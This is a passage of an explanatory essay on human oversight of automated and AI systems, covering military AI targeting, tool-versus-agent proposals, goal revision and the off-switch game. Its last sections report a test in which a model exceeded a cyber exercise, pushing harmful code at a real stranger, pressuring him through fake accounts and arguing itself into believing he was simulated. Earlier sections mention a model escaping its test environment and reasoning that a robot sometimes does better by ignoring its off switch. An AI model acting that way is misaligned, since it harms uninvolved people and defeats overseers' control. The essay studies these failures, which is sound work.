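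The trial measured how well the radiologists and the AI did together, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. But the arrangement had advantages over a typical approval desk. A radiologist looked at the image in every case and could point to something in the image when disagreeing with the AI. The AI also assigned a second reader to the women most likely to need one.

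### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded from at least two missiles. Other reports put the deaths as high as 180.

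American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), it helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Human users can check the labels that other AI programs in the system have put on the data, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

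With Maven's help, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Officers could have had longer than 86 seconds to review each target, because many people can review targets at the same time and can start long before the war. If two people spent an hour each on every one of 1,000 targets, the work would take 2,000 hours, which a staff of 50 working eight-hour days could finish in five days. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years.

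A target file prepared that early can go out of date. Some of the intelligence was several years old, according to Newswav, and officials reportedly added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack, so there was much more to review. The school's site had once been part of the military complex next door, which has led to speculation that it was already on a target list from that time, though it is unclear whether it was.

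If that is what happened, more time with the file would not have helped a reviewer, because all the information in it would have been old and would have indicated that the site was military. The reviewer would have needed a recent picture or a local map. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy, which President Trump made a priority in this war, had historically mattered less to the Defense Intelligence Agency than Iran's missiles. This may partly explain why some files were out of date.

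The pace after the first day is harder to explain by early preparation. O'Connor reports 13,000 targets struck by the end of the first month, or about 400 a day after the opening strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted in the article, says that the time officers have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He was talking about such targeting systems in general, so his remark is not evidence of how long anyone spent on the school.

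Citing American officials, the press has attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The public evidence is strongest for outdated intelligence. On AI, The New York Times reported in March only that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It also said that Claude, which worked with Maven to identify points of interest, does not directly create targets. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

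Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This may well be true in the narrow sense that Maven worked as designed. Former officials told O'Connor much the same about AI systems in the war generally, and suggested that the people could not keep up. But a program that correctly processes an old record can still pass on an instruction error. Shortly after the war began, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, credited the technology and the troops with making 2,000 strikes in 48 hours possible, in Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*. If the software did help make strikes that fast, it is fair to ask whether the checking kept up.

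The strike might have happened even without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistake faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

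One such feature could be a hard limit that blocks any target without a recent image. It would not prevent an analyst from misreading a new image. Commanders would also want exceptions for targets that move or hide, but those exceptions would not apply to a school building.

### The inquiry

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a school had been hit. Within two weeks, investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), although Trump had claimed otherwise. Reuters (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, ordered a fuller inquiry that can lead to disciplinary action.

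On 19 May Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress say that the officer in charge, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command had kept it since, Egypt Independent reports. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had released no findings. UN-backed experts have listed the attack on the school as a possible American war crime, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

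The delay matters for safety as well as for justice. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The crew that brought the Lion Air plane safely to Jakarta left most of the fault out of their report, and the next crew faced the same fault. Officers may have corrected their target lists privately after Minab, but outsiders cannot tell, and the command whose strikes are under investigation seems to have a say in when they find out.

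### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest condition to measure and the first one an organisation cuts when it wants speed. At its start, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. Checking each one for half an hour would have taken 10,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 270 people. An organisation that advertises human review should be able to show that it employs enough reviewers for the number of cases and the time each one needs. Extra time helps little, though, if reviewers spend it rereading the machine's output.

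Reviewers also need independent evidence, and this is probably the most important condition. The child protection staff had the caller's account, and Petrov knew what a first strike should look like. A second reviewer who sees only the same file adds much less, as does a second missile sensor that makes the same mistakes as the first.

People overseeing a machine need the authority to stop it before anyone has found the cause of a problem, as Knight's engineers did. That authority also has to be safe to use. Egypt Independent reports that Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was fired after his agency's analysis undermined Trump's account of how effective some strikes had been. A junior analyst with doubts about a target might conclude that raising them is risky. Authority also achieves little without the other conditions. The Citigroup trader had full authority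 to cancel the order but clicked past 711 messages.

Practice is hardest to get where errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed the object they were looking for 7 percent of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 in 100 did. Airports deal with this by projecting fictional weapons onto the screens of real scanners, which keeps staff alert and shows how many weapons they miss. Few other organisations plant false cases among the decisions their reviewers approve, although it would be a fairly cheap way to produce the evidence Green asked for.

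The number of decisions limits how much human approval can do. The hypothetical program with 500 sites makes 500,000 decisions an hour and gets 1 in 200 wrong. To approve every decision at one minute each, the owners would need more than 8,300 reviewers working at once, and at that pace the reviewers would probably still miss many of the errors.

Checking a sample needs far fewer people. A random sample of 600 decisions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors, they would need to check 1,200 decisions, which would take 100 hours at five minutes each. A reviewer who finds an error must then ask whether the program treats every similar case the same way, since correcting one decision would not correct the others. Sampling would miss an error that affects 1 case in 100,000. It also finds errors only after the program has started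 making them. It could therefore work for benefit debts, which a government can refund, but someone still has to check every target before a missile strike.

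## Proposals to keep AI systems limited to the role of tools

Human approval often fails because the machine is already working at full speed when a person is supposed to check it. Several researchers propose addressing this at the design stage by building AI systems that can only advise or can act only within set limits. Their proposals differ mainly in what they restrict and who would enforce the restriction.

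### A map that does not drive

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent, a system that acts by itself to achieve a goal. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His counterexample was Google Maps, which planned routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

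Karnofsky argued that tools and agents differ only in what they do after calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His definition of a tool excludes some systems with fixed goals. Knight Capital's router could not change its task, but it traded by itself, so it counts as an agent.

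The proposal restricts only the second step, which the programmers leave unwritten but could just as easily write later. One early commenter imagined a program that works out how to bring about peace on earth and then displays "press Enter for achieving peace". The user would decide whether to press Enter but could hardly judge the program's plan.

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a tool AI asked for the best plan might recommend putting itself in charge, since that may be the best plan if the AI is the most effective resource available. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already answered Karnofsky in June 2012. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he listed several ways in which tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent.

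Karnofsky expected people to relax the restriction over time. For example, they might stop reviewing some of the program's requests for more data once it was clear that those steps worked. However, a good record can mislead people, as CrowdStrike's did.

### Why advisers may lose to agents

The best-known objection, from the writer Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is partly economic and partly technical.

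The economic part is about the slowest step in a process. Suppose a program takes one second to choose an investment and a person takes 59 seconds to approve it. Making the program infinitely fast would cut the total from 60 seconds to 59, while removing the person would cut it to one second. Gwern therefore found Knight's disaster unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could put many people between its programs and the market and stay profitable. People can also become the weaker partner. In chess contests between teams that each combined people and computers, the human players at first improved on the computer's moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

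The technical argument for agents is that they should also be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it receives. An agent can also do anything an adviser can, by only reporting. With enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than the adviser.

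"Worse" here means worse at the task, so the argument doesn't cover cases where the task itself is a mistake. A more capable agent given the bottle factory's order would make more bottles. The argument from speed is also much stronger against human approval than against hard limits. Knight could have enforced its $2 million limit automatically without noticeably delaying any trade. Competition could therefore remove most human oversight and still leave room for limits on scope, at least where those limits rarely block profitable work.

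Gwern's other point, that a map's advice changes the traffic when enough people follow it, is harder for Karnofsky to answer. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a side road, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The side road is never slower, so a map that finds each driver the quickest route will send all 1,000 down it, and every trip will take 20 minutes. If half of them stayed on the main road, the average would fall to 17.5 minutes. A system that only advises can therefore still repeat an error in every copy. Each driver was free to ignore the map, but none could have seen the problem from inside one car.

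### Many bounded services

Whereas Karnofsky had one advisory program in mind, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a large collection of specialised services, some of which would act. His standard example is translation. A translation program may need to know a great deal about history, law and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the text, so it has no use for more computers or influence.

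Under Drexler's proposal, each service would have a bounded task, limited resources and limited time. Developers would improve services separately from the copies in use, so they could test a stable product before releasing it. Different systems would also propose solutions and criticise one another's work. Drexler counted on ordinary incentives to enforce much of this, because customers want a particular job done well and he saw little extra value in an all-purpose agent that rewrites itself.

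Drexler partly agreed with Gwern about competition. He accepted that the advantage of speed in markets and battles may push people to hand tactical control to AI. But he argued that strategic decisions are different, because more is at stake, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice. This distinction is useful, but it offers little protection against failures like those at Knight, whose router made only tactical decisions, and on the 737 MAX.

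Drexler also warned that criminals could use the services, that companies could use them to make products more addictive, and that services working together might start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought people would probably build unsafe agents unless someone actively prevented it.

In his review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he was surprised that a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, because he had expected specialised systems for specialised jobs. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he thought they would probably be built. He still believed that a general model could fill a narrow role safely.

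The change weakens the checks between services. If the program that proposes a plan and the program that criticises it run on the same model, they may miss the same flaws. Drexler answers that developers can make copies of a model differ through further training and instructions. That probably helps, but developers would need to test how much.

### Barring a combination of three abilities

In his 2025 book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a legal ban on full-strength AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying. The chapter on alternatives, *Engineering the future*, gives the examples of an auction bidding program (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (highly capable). Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties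 need serious management.

Governments would enforce this mainly through hardware. Caps on computing power would keep companies from training the forbidden systems, and security mechanisms built into chips would help officials manage who can run powerful AI. Aguirre suggests that the United States build on its existing export controls.

Aguirre wants guarantees for systems within the permitted area. For each important property of a system, such as whether a person can shut it down, he wants its makers to state the probability of failure and justify that number, ideally with a mathematical proof about the program. Such proofs already work for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI will extend them to much larger programs.

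A proof of this kind shows that a program meets its specification. It could have prevented CrowdStrike's crash, because programmers can prove that a program never reads past the end of a list. It would not have helped with Robodebt, because the specification itself was unlawful.

Aguirre writes that an AI system being "more of a tool does not mean it is inherently safe", only that it isn't inherently unsafe, and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. He lists harms that would remain, including fraud, lost jobs, manipulative feeds and automated life-and-death decisions. He says people can "maybe" manage such tools, provided the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of 2025. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

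The programs behind the trading losses, the MAX crashes and the welfare debts would all easily pass Aguirre's test. None was general or especially intelligent, and Knight's router closely resembles Aguirre's harmless auction program. These cases are not an objection to the test, which is meant to stop a different disaster, people losing control of AI altogether. But the ordinary safeguards would still have to deal with widely copied mistakes.

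### An AI that explains but does not act

A group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes restricting the kind of system that developers build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research plan for a two-part system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data it receives, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Neither part would have a goal to achieve in the world.

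A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may persuade the other's supporters to stay at home, and a system that gained from being right might learn to exploit this. The plan includes several safeguards:

- The training objective does not depend on what happens in the real world after an answer.
- The system can make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist, or in which its answers affect nobody.
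- A second copy can check an answer and withhold it if publishing it would do harm.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power would make the system safer, because it would bring the system closer to the one best solution to its training problem. They say the evidence suggests that agents, by contrast, become less safe with more computing power.

Scientist AI could help researchers directly, but its most relevant use is as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. This would work at machine speed, so it partly answers Gwern's objection. It could also estimate uncertainty that an ordinary database does not record. For example, if a military target list might include a building without showing that the entry is years old, the guardrail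 could report a 20 percent chance that the building's use had changed.

People would still have to choose the threshold and decide what counts as harm. Suppose the owners block any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that takes a million actions a day, each just below that threshold, would cause about 100 serious harms a day even if the guardrail worked as designed. The guardrail would also need a cap on total risk, just as Citigroup's stock-by-stock limits needed an overall cap.

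Defining harm is harder. Bengio and colleagues write that it seems impossible to state formally what separates right from wrong behaviour without listing every case. If the department behind Robodebt had set a guardrail to count only budget losses as harm, it would have approved the letters. Use of the system would also be voluntary, so the plan relies on persuading developers and governments to prefer it.

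### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this is unnecessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes gradually. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

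In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rest their case partly on how slowly organisations change. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If adoption takes decades, companies and regulators have time to find failures and fix them, as they did with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen society's defences, an approach they call resilience, rather than forbid a type of system. Many institutions would handle enforcement, each in its own field.

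They object that a ban depends on a single point of control. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls that brittle. Aguirre's chip controls seem open to this criticism, since one leak or one uncooperative country could undo them. But the follow-up also warns that governments that fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. It acknowledges that many readers accept the pair's views on economics but not on safety.

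*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that slow adoption reflects institutions much more than the technology they are adopting. It adds that the 2024 survey probably missed the heaviest users, because it left out businesses that connect to AI models directly. The essay also disputes that a person working with AI will remain better than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in fast fields such as chess a person "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI", but believe that in many others people already perform about as well as anyone could. As a counterexample, the essay cites protein structures, which people predicted with about 40 percent accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90 percent.

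Resilience works well for errors that people can find and repair. Staged release and hard limits are ordinary engineering practices that would have prevented or greatly reduced several of the failures in trading and software. Resilience works much less well for irreversible errors such as a nuclear war, because nobody could learn from the first one. It also assumes that institutions want to correct their tools, and for years the Australian government did not.

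### From reading to acting

How people use AI today offers a partial test of Gwern's prediction. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 "agent tools" published between November 2024 and February 2026. These are functions a language model can call to do something outside itself, such as search the internet or send an email. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted the tools by what they let the model do and estimated their popularity from download counts, which were available for about a quarter of them.

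| Function | Example | Share of published functions | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search for concert tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyse | Check a website's accessibility | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Act | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Over those 16 months, the share of downloads that went to functions for acting rose from 27 to 65 percent. Among functions published by registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 percent. Gwern predicted this shift. But downloads of functions for reading must also have grown greatly, because total downloads grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and February 2026.

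Stein counts each download of a package as a use of every function in it, but a download doesn't show that anyone used any of them. About 90 percent of package downloads were for software and other computing work, where people can often undo a mistake. Most functions that take actions were for jobs with moderate stakes. Finance was the main exception. The number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months.

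Downloads also do not show whether a person approved each action. The same function can run with approval at every step or with none, depending on the settings. In an earlier survey that Stein cites, 68 percent of those using agents in practice restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The move from tools that read to tools that act therefore does not prove that people have given up control.

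Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* and found that they often made their products safer by making them less like agents. Some required a person to confirm deletions, some allowed only actions that users could undo, and one team replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between such measures and performance, which creates pressure against limiting the tools. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". IBM already had an AI ethics board, so developers elsewhere may be less careful.

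Some of the limits were also weaker than they looked. Developers often state an agent's rules in its written instructions, but one developer complained that such rules "are not really constraints" because the agent can break them. Another team came much closer to a hard limit by controlling which functions its agent could combine, so that it never used confidential sales data together with an internet search.

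AI developers may not be entirely free to choose tools over agents, either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build agents because customers want them, and that training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. If training alone can make a model behave like an agent, leaving out Karnofsky's second step may not be enough to limit a system to giving advice.

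The growth of general-purpose functions in Stein's data may matter more for limiting scope than the move to acting. These functions, such as those that operate a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of functions that can act. A bank can set a $500 cap on a function that only makes payments, but an agent with a browser could avoid the cap by logging in to the bank's website and paying there. Stein suggests requiring a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers, and the bank could enforce that itself, whichever function the agent used.

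## Systems that can question their goals

Limits on AI systems rely on people to notice when a goal is wrong, and people often notice late or prefer not to act. A system able to question its own goal might seem safer because it could have shut down the bottle factory or held back the Robodebt letters without waiting for an owner or a minister. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system would correct itself, and tests of current AI models offer some evidence.

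### The soldier and the general

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which it reconstructs from two premises. The first is that AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The standard illustration is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them.

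Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching a given goal, and it can serve any goal. General intelligence is the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and it could then also recognize that making paperclips is not a worthwhile goal.

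They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This comparison falls short of showing goal revision, because the general who withdraws has changed her plan but is still trying to win the war. They come closer with another example, a chess player who feels obliged to abandon a game because something more important has come up.

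Müller and Cannon's strongest point concerns a hypothetical Go program that could realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why it could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the program the first kind of thought but not the second.

If they are right, the main remaining danger is "highly capable instrumental AI" that people design or use badly, which is close to the case against widely used tools. But they don't promise that a system able to reflect on its goals would be safe. They say there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, and that a very intelligent system might come to accept this view. Reflection could then lead a system away from what people want without any fault in its reasoning.

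### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a very intelligent AI could think about its goal but doubts that it would often change it. The AI needs a standard to judge whether another goal is better, and that standard is its present goal. A paperclip-making AI that considers protecting ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which in most situations is to go on making them.

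The bottle factory has the same problem. Suppose its program can rewrite its own goal and considers switching from output to profit. It would make a million bottles a month with output as the goal, but only 200,000 with profit as the goal, because customers want no more. If the program compares the two goals by the number of bottles made, it will keep the mistaken goal even after examining it. To do better, it would need some standard other than output, such as information about what the owner wanted the bottles for.

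Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker, and any paperclips it finds, unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem protection as its goal. In return it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maker accepts and really does change its goal, but only because the change leads to more paperclips, which was its old goal.

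He answers the challenge about arbitrary limits in a similar way. The Go program can consider the statement that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the program may correctly conclude that the statement is false. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the program may conclude that it is true and carry on, since it has no goal that concerns suffering.

People do change their goals, which seems to count against Häggström. He suggests this is partly because they don't know clearly what their final goals are. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a system may be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it. He adds that people's real final goals may be basic drives such as eating and breathing, which they don't revise either, and that AI systems may also differ from people because of how developers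 train them. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a score and the system learns to raise it. Some programs trained on video games found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by going round in circles. Getting better at raising the score doesn't make such a program more likely to question the score.

Häggström's reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent system can learn them, and learning them compels the system to act on them. He is sceptical that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that part of his case is circular because it assumes a system can have a stable final goal. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, but only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a sincere moral judgement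 brings a reason or motive to act. Even that view would offer little protection because, as Dung points out, it implies only that an AI which calls killing wrong and then kills was not making a sincere moral judgement.

Häggström's mechanism best fits a system with one clear goal. It applies less obviously to a language model, which learns from human writing and later training and may have no single final goal. The argument gives good reason not to rely on a system to correct its own goal, but it doesn't prove that no system ever will.

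### Goals that drift

Designers might avoid the problem by letting a system judge its goal by some other standard, such as the arguments people put to it. But its goals could then drift away from what people want. Häggström pictures a system's successive goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path might end at a single moral truth, end at one of several stable points, or never settle. Designers would need to know which starting points lead to good goals, but nobody knows this.

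He also remarks that people's flexible goals make them easy for others to influence. A system that responds to good arguments may respond to bad ones too. The Claude model that ran an office vending machine gave steep discounts to employees who simply asked for them.

Small risks add up over many revisions. If each revision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a goal that people would reject, the chance that 1,000 revisions produce no such goal is only 37 percent.

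Goal revision is harder to manage when a program has many copies. If 500 copies share every revision, one bad revision reaches all of them, as the CrowdStrike file did. If each copy revises its goal separately, they will start to disagree, which could alert people to a mistake, as it might among 500 clerks. But the owners would then have 500 different programs to oversee. They would also learn less from a staged release, because a copy that behaved well in the first week might have a different goal by the fourth.

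A system that protects its goal is dangerous in another way. If it keeps its goal because adopting another would make the current one less likely to be achieved, it has the same reason to stop people from changing the goal or switching the system off.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

A third design is meant to avoid both stubbornness and drift. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what a person values but doesn't know exactly what that is. The aim never changes, but the robot's estimate of what the person values does. Robots usually have a reason to disable their off switches, even if their only goal is to fetch coffee, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on the paper, puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The paper analyzes when a robot would prefer to leave the switch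 alone.

The robot can take an action at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +40 to the person with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off is worth 0. The other choices are worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12
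- asking a person who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.

A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot therefore gains 0.4 × 30 = 12 by asking, which is the expected loss it avoids. If the person presses the off switch, a robot that has the same goals as the person treats this as evidence that the action was bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth:

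0.6 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 30 × e = 24 − 36e

Asking is worth more than 12 only if e, the chance that the person is wrong, is below one third. If the person is wrong 20 percent of the time, asking is worth 16.8. If the person is wrong 40 percent of the time, it is worth only 9.6, and the robot would serve the person better by ignoring the off switch. Ignoring it is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

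Adult overseers can be unreliable too. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the machine's advice was right and 46 percent when the advice was wrong. If a person allowed good actions and stopped bad ones at those rates, asking them would be worth 13.2, barely more than acting at once. Asking would be worth 9.6 at the inexperienced radiologists' rates of 80 and 20 percent. These figures only illustrate how easily the benefit of asking can disappear, because rating a mammogram differs from approving a robot's plan.

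The benefit of asking also shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 36.5 and asking is worth 38 − 39.5e, so asking is better only if the person is wrong less than about 4 percent of the time. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to ask anyone who might make a mistake. If the bottle factory's program were certain that its owner wanted as many bottles as possible, it would make the original mistake and have a reason to prevent the owner from stopping it.

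Several assumptions make the game look safer than real oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the person errs mainly when little is at stake, but the Citigroup trader clicked through a confirmation for $196 billion of orders. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

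The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. The bottle factory's owner, who had no news of the market, would probably have approved another month of production. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to incomplete information. The original game also assumes that waiting does not reduce the payoff. In the example above, if a delay reduced the payoff by more than 12, acting without asking would be better even if the person never made mistakes.

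### A model that called its own attack harmful

The game is about an idealised robot. Today's language models can write criticisms of an instruction, but a test that went wrong in July 2026 suggests that they don't always act on those criticisms.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure that person. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)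 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

People discovered the problem from evidence other than the model's account. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

The exercise was legitimate, but the model pursued it in the wrong way. The incident therefore tests whether a model can stop itself, the lowest tier of reflection that Lewis and Sarkadi describe, rather than whether it can revise a goal.

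Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

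After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications.

A direct order worked much better. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays, though that is still far too often for a hard limit. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an order would usually come in the operator's instructions rather than in the model's summary, and the model might obey it more reliably there.

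Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six often continued in situations where, if asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

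### How the models justified carrying on

The models often attacked without any sign of having considered the harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the replays in which it attacked included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Mythos 5 also treated the moral rule against attacking strangers as permission to attack one, arguing that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise.

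All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favours reasoning that lets them finish, but they lack the training details to confirm this. As with Häggström's paperclip maker, the task influences the judgement that is supposed to check it. But the paperclip maker understands the facts and doesn't care, whereas Mythos 5 often got the facts wrong in ways that suited its task.

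Some models corrected themselves, but only partly. In some replays, a model dropped a plan to attack one target after thinking about the harm, but later attacked the maintainer. Models that stopped usually did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

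| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
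| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

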